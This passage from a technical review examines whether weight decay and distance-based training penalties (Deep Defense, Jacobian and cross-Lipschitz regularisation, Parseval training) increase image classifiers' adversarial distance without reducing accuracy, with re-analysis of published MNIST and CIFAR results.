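| 50 | less than 0.00000001 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 |

When the weights are large, only misclassified images matter to training, which comes close to minimising what Tanay and Griffin call the error distance. This is how far the training images lie on the wrong side of the boundary, on average, counting correctly classified images as zero. A small error distance usually means few training errors, but many images could each be wrong by a tiny amount.

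With small weights, f is almost a straight line over the range of the data, so both images matter about equally. Minimising the loss then means maximising the average signed distance over the whole training set. Support vector machines (SVMs), another common type of linear classifier, use f(z) = max(1 − z, 0) and have the same two extremes.

Weight decay adds λ||w||² to the loss, where λ sets its strength. If λ is small, the weights can grow, and training mostly corrects the remaining errors, even on noisy or unusual images. If λ is large, the weights stay small, and training moves the boundary away from most of the data, even if that leaves some images misclassified.

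### The tilting angle

When the two classes are equally large, the average signed distance depends on only one thing about the boundary, which is its angle. Let u be the weights divided by their norm, and c the constant b divided by the same norm. An image x in the positive class has a signed distance of u·x + c, and one in the negative class has −(u·x + c). Averaging over each class replaces x with the class's mean image, or centroid. If the centroids are j (positive) and i (negative), the average over both classes is

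½[(u·j + c) − (u·i + c)] = ½ u·(j − i) = ½ ||j − i|| cos θ.

Here θ is the angle between the weights and the line joining the two centroids, which Tanay and Griffin call the tilting angle. When θ = 0, the boundary is perpendicular to that line and the average distance reaches its maximum, half the distance between the centroids. As θ approaches 90 degrees, the average distance falls to zero, so tiny changes are enough to move images across the boundary.

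A classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer centroid has a tilting angle of zero. Strong weight decay pushes the tilting angle of other linear classifiers towards zero. Whether this also makes them more accurate depends on how the images vary around their centroids.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each input has two features, and the class means are (1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3). Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The class means are further apart in the first feature, but the second is more reliable because its gap of 0.6 between the classes is six times its standard deviation.

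For a boundary through the origin with unit weights u = (u₁, u₂), the signed distances have mean u₁ + 0.3u₂ and standard deviation √(u₁² + 0.01u₂²). Accuracy is the probability that a signed distance is positive. Here are four possible directions for the weights:

| Direction of the weights | Tilting angle | Average signed distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0.995), overfitted | 79° | 0.20 | 92% |
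| (0.033, 0.999), most accurate | 71° | 0.33 | 99.9% |
| (0.1, 0.995), slightly past the peak | 68° | 0.40 | 99.8% |
| (0.958, 0.287), line between the centroids | 0° | 1.04 | 86% |

The first direction gives the first feature a negative weight, although higher values of that feature indicate the positive class. A few noisy points in a small training set could cause this mistake. Weight decay that corrects it raises the average distance from 0.20 to 0.33 and accuracy from 92% to 99.9%.

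Going further means relying more on the first feature. The average distance more than triples because the means are far apart in that feature, but accuracy drops to 86% because the feature is noisy. Counting misclassified points as zero instead of negative does not remove the conflict. The average for the last direction would be 1.11, and the other three would not change to two decimal places.

Accuracy hardly changes near its peak, while the distance is still rising steadily, so moving slightly past the peak (third row) adds 20% to the distance and lowers accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points. An accuracy condition with a margin of half a point would allow this, although the error rate triples, from 0.08% to 0.24%.

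The example also shows when weight decay cannot improve both distance and accuracy. With unlimited training data, logistic regression without weight decay would already find the most accurate direction, so adding weight decay could increase distance only by reducing accuracy. If both features were equally noisy, however, the direction of the line between the centroids would maximize both.

### Support vector machines on handwritten digits

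Tanay and Griffin tested the theory on MNIST by training 3,645 SVMs, one for each of the 45 pairs of digits at each of 81 regularisation strengths. They used 3,000 training images per class and varied λ from 0.1 to 10 million.

Training error was lowest when λ was small, and the average signed distance on the training set was highest when λ was large. Test error was lowest at an intermediate value. Strengthening the regularisation up to that value reduced overfitting, so test accuracy improved as the boundary moved away from the data. Beyond it, the classifier underfitted and test error rose.

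The risk of a strongly tilted boundary depended on how hard the digits were to tell apart. Sevens and nines look alike, so a weakly regularised SVM has to tilt its boundary a long way to classify the last few training images correctly. Zeros and ones are easy to separate, so there is much less to gain from tilting.

At the strongest settings, a badly placed boundary also added to the errors. The average signed distance does not depend on b, so training that does little except maximise this distance does almost nothing to put the boundary in the right place between the classes. Tanay and Griffin give this as the reason for the very high training and test errors on ones and eights at λ = 10 million. Adjusting b after training could probably remove some of these errors, because they come from the boundary's position rather than its angle.

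### Linear classifiers with little overfitting to correct

The earliest results on weight decay and adversarial distance look less favourable. Szegedy and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all ten MNIST digits with three strengths of weight decay. The last column shows their average distortion on the training set, converted to an L2 distance.

| Weight decay | Training error | Test error | Average distortion | L2 distance |
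|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |

Each increase in weight decay raised the distance and reduced accuracy. The first increase raised the distance by 61% and the number of test errors by 27%, which is a significant loss of accuracy for handwritten digits.

This is consistent with Tanay and Griffin's results if all three settings were at or past the accuracy peak. The training and test errors suggest that they were. Even with the weakest weight decay, test error was only 0.7 points above training error, so there was little overfitting left to remove. Tanay and Griffin's SVMs had only 6,000 training images each, which left more room for overfitting. (The values of λ in the two experiments are not comparable, because the penalties have different scales.)

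Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, found a similar trade-off in logistic regression models that distinguish threes from sevens. They attacked each model with the one-step fast gradient sign method, changing every pixel by up to 0.25. No attack of that L-infinity size is stronger against a linear model.

| Model | Test error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
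| Ordinary training, no weight decay | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average "3" minus average "7" as weights | 5.2% | 60% |
| The same weights, trained further with L2 weight decay | 4% | 59% |
| Trained from scratch with strong L2 weight decay | about 4% | 64% |
| Trained from scratch with strong L1 weight decay | about 4% | 43% |

The second model uses the difference between the two centroids as its weights, so its tilting angle is zero. Training from a random start with strong L2 weight decay gave nearly the same result, as the theory predicts.

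L1 weight decay penalises the sum of the absolute weights. That suits this attack because a linear classifier's L-infinity distance is its score divided by that sum. But the penalty concentrates the weights on a few pixels. Galloway and colleagues found that changing a small number of well-chosen pixels could reduce the accuracy of a model with very strong L1 weight decay to chance. The model with L2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both kinds of attack.

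Galloway and colleagues consider a 40-point gain under attack worth the extra 2.4 points of test error. Earlier researchers had dismissed weight decay because a defence must not seriously harm accuracy, but Galloway and colleagues object that "serious harm" is too arbitrary to serve as a constraint. Stating a margin in advance answers much of this objection. The model makes 2.5 times as many errors as one trained ordinarily, so it would fail any strict margin, but a user who expects attacks might still prefer it.

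### Small neural networks

The linear argument carries over approximately to neural networks without normalisation layers. A ReLU network is linear close to any one image, and the norm of its gradient there takes the place of ||w||. Weight decay reduces this norm indirectly by shrinking the weights in every layer. If a four-layer network has no bias terms, shrinking all its weights by 10% multiplies its scores by 0.9⁴, a drop of 34%. Correctly classified images then contribute more to the loss, so training can reduce the loss more by keeping the boundary away from them.

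Tanay and Griffin describe strong weight decay as a simple form of adversarial training, but Galloway and colleagues distinguish the two. In a linear classifier, adversarial training with L2 changes of size ε turns the loss on an image into f(||w||(s − ε)), where s is the image's distance from the decision boundary. This subtracts ε from every distance, while weight decay changes the multiplier ||w||. If ε is larger than most of the distances, nearly every training image counts as misclassified and training can break down, as it did in Galloway and colleagues' experiments at ε = 0.5. Too much weight decay makes a model underfit, but they found no comparable instability.

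Tanay and Griffin trained two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the ten MNIST digits. One had a weight decay of 0.0001 and the other 0.1, with all other settings the same. The network with stronger weight decay had a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the other. Its training and test errors were about equal, so it was overfitting less.

The improvement in accuracy, about 40 fewer errors on 10,000 test images, is probably real. Even if the two networks never misclassified the same image, McNemar's z would be 40/√280, or about 2.4. But Tanay and Griffin trained each version only once and reported no strengths in between, so the experiment does not show where accuracy peaks.

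There is less evidence on distance. Tanay and Griffin picked one random image of each digit and altered it until the network classified it as the next digit with 0.95 probability. The changes had larger L2 norms for the strongly regularised network and looked more like meaningful alterations to the digits.

They also rescaled each network's scores so that its median confidence on the test set was 0.95. This was sensible because weight decay lowers confidence, and without rescaling, a less confident network would need larger changes to the image to reach 0.95 even if its boundary were in the same place. But ten images are too few for a reliable average, and the attack aimed for a confident answer in one chosen class rather than the nearest error. The experiment is therefore evidence that stronger weight decay increases the distance, but it doesn't measure the average adversarial distance.

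Tanay and Griffin contrast their result with an earlier test by Goodfellow and colleagues, who applied L1 weight decay to a different MNIST network. With a coefficient of 0.0025, that network's training error stayed above 5%, and smaller coefficients gave no benefit. Weight decay evidently does not improve every small network, and the type of penalty and the training settings may both matter.

Galloway and colleagues also trained four-layer networks without normalisation layers on a harder dataset, CIFAR-10, using a weight decay of either 0.001 or zero. Under projected gradient descent attacks, the network with weight decay was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate for L-infinity changes below 16/255. For larger changes, the network without weight decay was more accurate, but its accuracy had already fallen to about 15%.

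Because the average distance is the area under the robustness curve, a lead of 3 to 6 points over that range adds about 0.002 to 0.004 to the average L-infinity distance. The network loses some of this gain at larger perturbations, where the curves cross. The gain is small, and part of it may reflect better accuracy, because the two curves fell at similar rates and the weight decay curve was higher throughout the range.

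Tanay and Griffin doubt that their findings extend to deeper models. In their experience, weight decay helps less as a model becomes more non-linear. They leave open whether this is a fundamental limit or a superficial problem that might be solved by paying more attention to the scale of the scores.

### What normalisation layers change

Most modern image networks contain normalisation layers, which keep the size of the weights feeding into them from affecting the size of the scores. The best-known type, batch normalisation (batch norm), takes each channel of a layer's output, subtracts its mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the layer's weights doubles both the output and its standard deviation, so the division cancels the change.

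Weight decay on those weights therefore affects the speed of learning but cannot shrink the network's scores in the way Tanay and Griffin's argument requires. If the weights double, their gradient halves, so each step is only a quarter as large relative to the weights. Without weight decay, the weights tend to grow during training, which slows learning. Weight decay prevents this growth and so keeps the steps from becoming too small.

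A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street tests this explanation with a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. The network reached about 91% test accuracy with weight decay on all layers, and 89.5% without it on the convolutional layers, each of which feeds into batch norm. The researcher then raised the learning rate of those layers during training to make up for their growing weights, still without weight decay there, and final accuracy returned to 91%. In this network, weight decay on those layers helped by changing how fast they learned. The experiment included no attacks, so it does not show whether adversarial distance also changed.

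*New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) also found that the weights kept growing without weight decay, and that adding it improved accuracy slightly. The paper treats this growth as a source of adversarial vulnerability. But if the next layer cancels the scale of the weights, growth alone cannot bring the boundary closer to the data, so any effect on distance must come from a change in the weights' direction.

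The final layer is usually an exception. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (2024) explains that no normalisation layer normally follows it, so shrinking its weights still shrinks the scores. Weight decay can therefore still change how the loss treats correctly classified images, but through fewer layers.

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva et al., 2019) compares the effect of weight decay in networks with and without batch norm. The networks had two hidden layers, with batch norm on at most one of them. The results are for MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. The attack changed each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values have a standard deviation of 1.

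| Batch norm | Weight decay | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 98.19% | 53.2% |
| No | Yes | 97.62% | 87.9% |
| Yes | No | 98.22% | 8.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.23% | 66.2% |

Weight decay greatly improved robust accuracy in both networks, but it reduced test accuracy by 0.6 points without batch norm and by 2.0 points with it. Test errors rose by 31% in the first case and more than doubled in the second. Even the smaller loss is considerable for MNIST, so neither network clearly meets the accuracy condition.

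Galloway and colleagues chose the strength of weight decay for a linear model and reused it unchanged, so a weaker setting might have given a better trade-off between distance and accuracy. They think the scaling of the loss still has an effect in networks with batch norm, but a smaller one. Their results fit that view, although a network with one normalised layer is a much easier case than one with dozens.

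Evidence from deeper networks is less encouraging. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reduced the norms of the convolutional and fully connected layers and held the norms of the batch-norm layers at a fixed value. Robust accuracy stayed about as low as it was without regularisation. The paper concludes that regularising norms is an ineffective way to improve robustness.

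### Recent tests on deeper networks

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ResNet-18, which uses batch norm, on CIFAR-10 with weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01. They averaged three runs per setting. Each attack could change every pixel by up to 8/255.

Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack, using only the network's outputs. Against ensembles of networks trained on the full dataset, robust accuracy stayed between 36% and 42% for weight decay up to 0.008, while test accuracy fell by at most 5 points. Robust accuracy varied more, from 32% to 46%, for ensembles whose members each trained on a separate part of the data. Zimmer and Karame conclude that stronger weight decay helps against this attack, which they attribute to smoother models.

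These figures are weak evidence about adversarial distance, because the attack had only 500 queries per image. Risse and colleagues used stronger attacks and found 0% robust accuracy at the same perturbation size for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. If 500 random attempts fail to fool a network, it may still misclassify an input very close to the original image.

The other attack used adversarial examples made for different networks, and weaker weight decay helped against it. The ensembles with divided data reached 65% robust accuracy at a weight decay of 0.000002, with 77% test accuracy. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to less regularised networks having gradients that point in different directions from those of the attacker's networks, so the attacker's changes transfer less well. But a change that fools another network may not point towards the nearest error in this one, so robust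 accuracy against transferred examples can rise while the adversarial distance shrinks.

The best results for both accuracy and robustness come from combining weight decay with adversarial training. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2023) studies robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls late in adversarial training. In its experiments with a fixed weight decay coefficient λ, small values allowed robust overfitting, while large values prevented the network from fitting the training data.

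Their method recalculates λ at every training step as

λ = a × (norm of the loss gradient) / (norm of the weights),

where a is a constant chosen in advance. The pull of weight decay therefore stays in a fixed proportion to the pull of the classification loss. If the loss gradient doubles while the weights stay the same size, λ doubles too.

The table compares the best fixed λ for each dataset with the adaptive method. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255.

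| Dataset | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.31% → 87.08% | 45.19% → 50.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.15% → 61.39% | 22.53% → 27.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.87% → 48.46% | 16.73% → 19.74% |
| Street-view house numbers | 92.04% → 93.04% | 44.16% → 47.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.96% → 85.42% | 78.73% → 79.24% |
| Flowers | 90.98% → 90.39% | 32.35% → 39.22% |

Test accuracy and robust accuracy both rose on five of the six datasets. On Flowers, test accuracy fell by 0.59 points, which meant about 7% more errors. The baseline was fair in that Ghiasi and colleagues tried up to twice as many values for the fixed λ as for the adaptive constant. But they chose both settings for robust accuracy on validation images, so a fixed λ chosen for ordinary accuracy might have narrowed the gap in test accuracy.

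Ghiasi and colleagues did not measure average distances, but the CIFAR-10 figures allow a rough estimate. If robust accuracy fell linearly as perturbation size increased from zero to 8/255, the average L-infinity distance, with each distance capped at 8/255, would rise from 0.0203 to 0.0215, about 6%. The uncapped average could have risen by more or less than this, depending on the distances above 8/255.

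The adaptive method also reduced the norm of the CIFAR-10 network's weights from 35.6 to 7.1. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that smaller weights may help explain the better results. This is hard to establish in a network with batch norm, because weight decay also changes the speed of learning. One could test it by reproducing the adaptive method's learning speed without weight decay, as in the Jane Street experiment, and checking whether the gain in robust accuracy remains.

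## Do training penalties aimed at the distance preserve accuracy?

Training penalties aimed at the distance to the decision boundary can preserve accuracy if they are not too strong. In small networks, they have typically raised the average adversarial distance by anywhere from a third to a factor of nearly three, often with no detectable loss of accuracy. Stronger penalties reduce accuracy. One published loss on handwritten digits was described as insignificant but is far too large to be due to chance. Many of the distances were computed with DeepFool alone, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

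Weight decay affects the distance only by shrinking the weights, and normalisation layers can cancel the effect of that shrinking. Most of the penalties below depend instead on the network's scores and gradients, so training cannot reduce them by shrinking weights that a later layer rescales.

Unless stated otherwise, the distances in this section are relative, meaning the L2 distance divided by the L2 norm of the image. The averages count any change of answer, including on images the network already gets wrong.

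### Deep Defense

*Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) trains a network to increase the distances that DeepFool estimates for it. Each DeepFool step depends on the network's scores and gradients, which depend on its weights, so one can calculate how a small change to any weight would alter the estimated distance. In the linear example from the first section, the score is 2, the weights are (3, 4) and the distance is 2/5 = 0.4. Raising the constant b by 0.1 would increase the distance to 2.1/5 = 0.42. For deep networks, Yan and colleagues write the DeepFool search as an extra network that shares the classifier's weights, so that ordinary training software can calculate the effect of every weight at once.

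The simplest way to use these calculations would be to subtract the average distance from the training loss. Yan and colleagues found that this linear reward made it hard to balance robustness and accuracy, because a few extremely robust images dominated it and images near the boundary had too little influence.

They minimise this sum instead:

classification loss + λ Σ exp(−cρ) over correctly classified images + λ Σ exp(dρ) over misclassified images

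Here ρ is an image's estimated relative distance, and λ, c and d are positive constants. The penalty on a correctly classified image shrinks quickly as ρ grows. With c = 25, the setting for MNIST, raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.06 reduces the penalty by 0.063, while raising it from 0.20 to 0.21 reduces the penalty by only 0.0015. Once an image is reasonably far from the boundary, sacrificing accuracy to move it farther therefore reduces the penalty very little.

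For misclassified images, the penalty instead grows with distance, so training pulls the boundary towards them and may eventually pull it past them, which corrects the error. Rewarding distance on these images would make their errors harder to correct.

Yan and colleagues used the method to fine-tune, or further train, networks that had already finished ordinary training. The table compares each network before and after fine-tuning.

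| Network | Relative distance | Test accuracy | Change in accuracy, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.111 → 0.225 | 98.31% → 98.65% | +2.0 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.205 → 0.284 | 99.02% → 99.34% | +2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 0.0259 → 0.0532 | 79.74% → 81.70% | +3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 0.0420 → 0.0558 | 89.64% → 89.96% | +0.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.00298 → 0.00454 | 56.91% → 57.11% | +0.6 |
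| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.00163 → 0.00243 | 69.64% → 69.66% | +0.1 |

The last column is an approximate check. The published figures are overall accuracies, so it treats the two networks as if they had been tested on separate images. If they make e₁ and e₂ errors on n images each, the standard error of the difference, counted in images, is

√[e₁(1 − e₁/n) + e₂(1 − e₂/n)].

Differences in accuracy of more than about two standard errors are unlikely to be due to chance. A network and its fine-tuned version probably make many of the same errors, and if so, a paired test would detect smaller differences.

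The average adversarial distance rose by 33% to 105% across the six networks, and test accuracy did not fall on any of them. The gain in accuracy is clear for the ConvNet, fairly clear for LeNet and borderline for the fully connected network. For the other three, the 95% intervals include zero change and rule out only losses larger than about 0.4 to 0.55 percentage points, depending on the network. If the largest acceptable loss were half a point, the data would narrowly fail to rule out a larger one for two of these three networks, although a paired test might settle the matter.

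The accuracy gains may come partly from the extra training. The MNIST networks received five more passes through the data and the CIFAR-10 networks received 50, but the baseline figures in the table were measured before this stage. Yan and colleagues plot the results of fine-tuning the same networks on ordinary images but leave them out of the table. On the ConvNet, two other forms of fine-tuning also raised accuracy, to 80.48% and 80.65%, so about 0.8 points of Deep Defense's two-point gain may not be specific to its penalty. Yan and colleagues don't describe a separate validation set for choosing λ, c and d. If they chose these settings by test accuracy, chance would inflate the results slightly.

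The constants still control a trade-off between distance and accuracy. On LeNet, Yan and colleagues tried values of c from 5 to 45. Larger values gave higher accuracy, while c = 5 gave high robustness but low accuracy. With a small c, the penalty is nearly a straight line over the usual range of distances, so it behaves more like the linear reward.

### Jacobian regularisation

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise steep scores instead of running an attack during training. They start from the linear estimate that DeepFool uses at each step. If z_c is the score of the correct class and z_k that of a rival, the estimated distance to the nearest error is the smallest value, over all the rivals, of

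|z_c − z_k| / ||∇z_c − ∇z_k||.

The Jacobian J is the table of all these gradients, with one row per class. Its norm ||J|| is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For any two vectors, the squared length of their difference is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths, so the denominator above is at most √2 ||J||. The estimated distance is therefore at least

(smallest lead over a rival) / (√2 ||J||).

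Suppose the correct class leads its closest rival by 2, and the gradients of their scores are (3, 0) and (0, 4). All the other scores have zero gradient and are much lower. The difference between the two gradients has length 5, so the estimated distance is 2/5 = 0.4. The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is also 5, so the lower bound is 2/(5√2), or about 0.28. This bound applies to the linear estimate and not to the true distance, so it is not a certified radius.

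Jakubovitz and Giryes add λ times the norm of the Jacobian, combined over the training images, to the classification loss. Minimizing the classification loss increases the correct class's lead, while the penalty limits how quickly the scores change with the input. Both are needed, because scaling down all the scores shrinks the Jacobian without moving the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the Jacobian is the matrix of weights, so the penalty is a form of weight decay.

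The scores in their MNIST network probably shrank somewhat. The average norm of the Jacobian fell from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, while the average distance rose by a factor of only 1.7.

They apply the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training. On MNIST, this gave slightly better results than using the penalty from the beginning, with an accuracy of 98.44% instead of 98.35% and a distance of 0.342 instead of 0.329. They attribute this to the network first learning purely for accuracy and then needing only a small adjustment.

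| Dataset | Relative distance | Test accuracy | Change in accuracy, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.207 → 0.342 | 99.08% → 98.44% | −4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0121 → 0.0342 | 88.79% → 89.16% | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0061 → 0.0155 | 59.64% → 59.20% | −0.6 |

The Jacobian penalty reduced accuracy on MNIST by a statistically significant amount, although Jakubovitz and Giryes say that none of the defences they tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10 changed accuracy significantly. The number of errors rose from 92 to 156 per 10,000 images, an increase of 70%. Networks with 92 and 156 errors can disagree on at most 248 images, so a paired test would also find the difference significant, with McNemar's z at least 64/√248, or 4.1. One could still decide that a loss of 0.64 percentage points is acceptable in exchange for 66% more distance.

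On CIFAR-10, the distance nearly tripled, and the small gain in accuracy could easily be chance, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.2. The CIFAR-100 result is less certain because its interval extends to a loss of 1.8 points.

The MNIST loss depends on the strength of the penalty. Jakubovitz and Giryes tried ten values of λ on each dataset, including these:

| λ | MNIST distance | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
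|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.207 | 99.08% | 0.0121 | 88.79% |
| 0.01 | 0.263 | 98.97% | 0.0180 | 88.76% |
| 0.1 | 0.342 | 98.44% | 0.0269 | 89.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.335 | 96.92% | 0.0342 | 89.16% |
| 1 | 0.335 | 95.24% | 0.0408 | 87.82% |

At λ = 0.01, the MNIST distance was 27% larger than without the penalty, with only 11 more errors, a difference well within chance. The main MNIST result uses λ = 0.1, which gave the largest distance of the ten values tried. Above that value, accuracy kept falling and the distance stopped improving. On CIFAR-10, the distance peaked at 0.0483 with λ = 2, where accuracy was 86.30%. At λ = 5, the distance had fallen to 0.0460 and accuracy to 81.46%. Too strong a penalty can therefore reduce the distance as well as the accuracy, whereas the distance kept growing with weight decay in the linear classifiers of the previous section.

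These accuracies are from the test set, and the paper mentions no validation set. The chosen CIFAR-10 setting tied for the highest test accuracy of the ten, so its gain of 0.37 points may be partly due to selection. The distance nearly tripled, and selection cannot explain an increase that large.

### Penalties on the loss and on score differences

An older method, which Drucker and Le Cun published in 1992, penalises the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the input. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested this penalty as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They add λ times the squared length of the gradient to the training loss, so that a small change to the image has little effect on the classification loss.

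A network could satisfy this penalty by becoming overconfident, as defensively distilled networks did, without moving its boundary. But Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their penalised networks were less confident than ordinary networks, giving higher probabilities to the other classes.

They chose the λ with the best validation accuracy on adversarial examples made for other models, provided that accuracy on ordinary images was at least 97% of normal. This condition is loose for digits, because a network with 99% accuracy could drop to about 96%, making four times as many errors, and still pass. They report that the actual differences tended not to be significant.

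The penalised networks were good at resisting adversarial examples made for other models, but Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that the networks seemed vulnerable to attacks on their own gradients. Only attacks on a network's own gradients bear directly on its adversarial distance, and the paper reports no average distances. In a small study in the same paper, 11 people judged altered digits. They saw the attacker's intended digit as the most plausible answer for 16.4% of the images made to fool the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. This suggests that fooling the penalised network required changes that were more meaningful to people.

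Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, penalise differences between the gradients of the classes' scores. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty averages ||∇z_k − ∇z_m||² over all pairs of classes and all training images. These differences are the denominators in the distance formula, so the penalty ignores any slope that all the scores share. Such a slope has no effect on the boundary, but the Jacobian penalty discourages it anyway. For K classes, the exact relation is

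Σ ||∇z_k − ∇z_m||² = 2K ||J||² − 2 ||Σ ∇z_k||²,

where the sum on the left runs over all ordered pairs. Jakubovitz and Giryes left the cross-Lipschitz penalty out of their CIFAR-100 tests because comparing every pair of classes took too long. By this formula, however, the K gradients used for the Jacobian penalty are enough.

Hein and Andriushchenko also proved lower bounds on the distance for networks with one hidden layer, by bounding how quickly the differences between class scores can change near each image. On MNIST, the penalty raised both these bounds and the distances found by an attack, and test error was similar to or lower than with weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training). This is the best evidence that any of these penalties moves the boundary itself, because a weak attack cannot inflate a proven lower bound.

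Their other results are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, the penalty did well on test error and attack distance when training included randomly altered images, but the proven lower bounds were not clearly better. On German traffic signs, dropout had significantly better accuracy than the penalty and similar attack distances. For a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the penalty made attack distances two to three times as large as weight decay and dropout did, but test accuracy was slightly worse and training was ten times slower. There are no lower bounds for that network, and the attack computed its direction only from the gradients at the original image, so it may overstate distances more than DeepFool does.

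Jakubovitz and Giryes compared all three gradient penalties on MNIST, but their main comparison was uneven. It used the second-phase result for the Jacobian penalty and one-phase results for its two rivals. They report the missing results separately:

| Penalty | One phase: distance, accuracy | Second phase: distance, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.234, 99.25% | 0.240, 99.44% |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.290, 98.64% | 0.300, 98.91% |
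| Jacobian | 0.329, 98.35% | 0.342, 98.44% |

A fair comparison keeps the order of the distances but changes which method best meets the accuracy condition. In the second phase, the cross-Lipschitz penalty raised the distance by 45% over the undefended network with 17 more errors, a difference of 1.2 standard errors. The Jacobian penalty at λ = 0.02 gave a slightly smaller distance (0.289) and slightly lower accuracy (98.76%), so it had no advantage at that level of robustness. The input-gradient penalty raised the distance by 16%, but errors fell from 92 to 56, a gain of 3.0 standard errors. Some of that gain may come from the extra training. The paper gives no result for a second phase without a penalty, so the two effects can't be separated.

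The ranking of the penalties also depends on the norm. On MNIST, the input-gradient penalty protected better than the Jacobian penalty against an attack that changes a few pixels by large amounts. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute this to their Jacobian penalty's focus on L2 distance. If an attack changes n pixels by A each, the L2 size is √n × A, so a network can have large L2 distances and still be vulnerable to changes in very few pixels.

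### Parseval training

A network's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) aims to keep this constant small by controlling every layer. If each of ten layers can double a change, the whole network can multiply it by up to 1,024. If no layer can enlarge a change, the hidden layers together cannot either.

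After each ordinary training step, Cisse and colleagues adjust a layer's weight matrix W as follows:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its inputs in different directions. The adjustment turns a singular value s into s(1 + β − βs²), which is smaller than s if s is above 1 and larger if s is below 1. With β = 0.0003, a value of 2 becomes 1.9982. Repeating this thousands of times holds the singular values close to 1. A Parseval network also takes a weighted average of two layers' outputs where a residual network would add them, because adding them could enlarge a change in the input.

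The table gives results without adversarial training. Robust accuracy is accuracy against the one-step fast gradient sign method, with changes of about 1% of the image's norm.

| Dataset | Test accuracy | Change, in standard errors | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.63% → 96.28% | +2.3 | 76.6% → 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.70% → 80.72% | +1.8 | 44.6% → 55.4% |
| Street-view house numbers | 98.38% → 98.13% | −2.2 | 92.7% → 93.6% |

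Cisse and colleagues write that Parseval networks were more accurate on all three datasets, but their figures show about 15% more errors on house numbers. The CIFAR accuracy gains are fairly credible, because the baseline was strong, with weight decay, batch norm and dropout, and they chose the settings on validation images. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes the method as competitive in accuracy on all these datasets and more robust than ordinary networks.

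Yan and colleagues found much smaller benefits from Parseval training when they measured average distance with DeepFool instead of testing against a one-step attack. On MNIST, the distance stayed at 0.111 for the fully connected network and went from 0.205 to 0.203 for LeNet. On CIFAR-10, it rose by 32% for the ConvNet but only 3% for the network-in-network, whose accuracy fell by 1.44 points, or 3.2 standard errors. These results come from a paper proposing a competing method, and Yan and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks, whereas Cisse and colleagues used Parseval training throughout. Still, the results show that the original gains against a one-step attack do not establish similar gains in distance.

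### Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples

A simpler approach is to keep the loss unchanged and train on DeepFool's adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues altered every training image with DeepFool, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned four trained networks on the altered images for five epochs. The average distance rose by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for the network-in-network on CIFAR-10.

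They also gave each network five more passes on the original images, which separates the effect of the adversarial examples from that of the extra training. The test errors were:

| Network | Original images | DeepFool examples | One-step examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
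| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Training on DeepFool examples reduced the error in every case, but only the 2.6-point improvement in the last row, at 4.5 standard errors, is clearly more than chance. The other improvements are at most 1.5 standard errors. Training on one-step examples made every network much less accurate and in some cases also reduced the distance.

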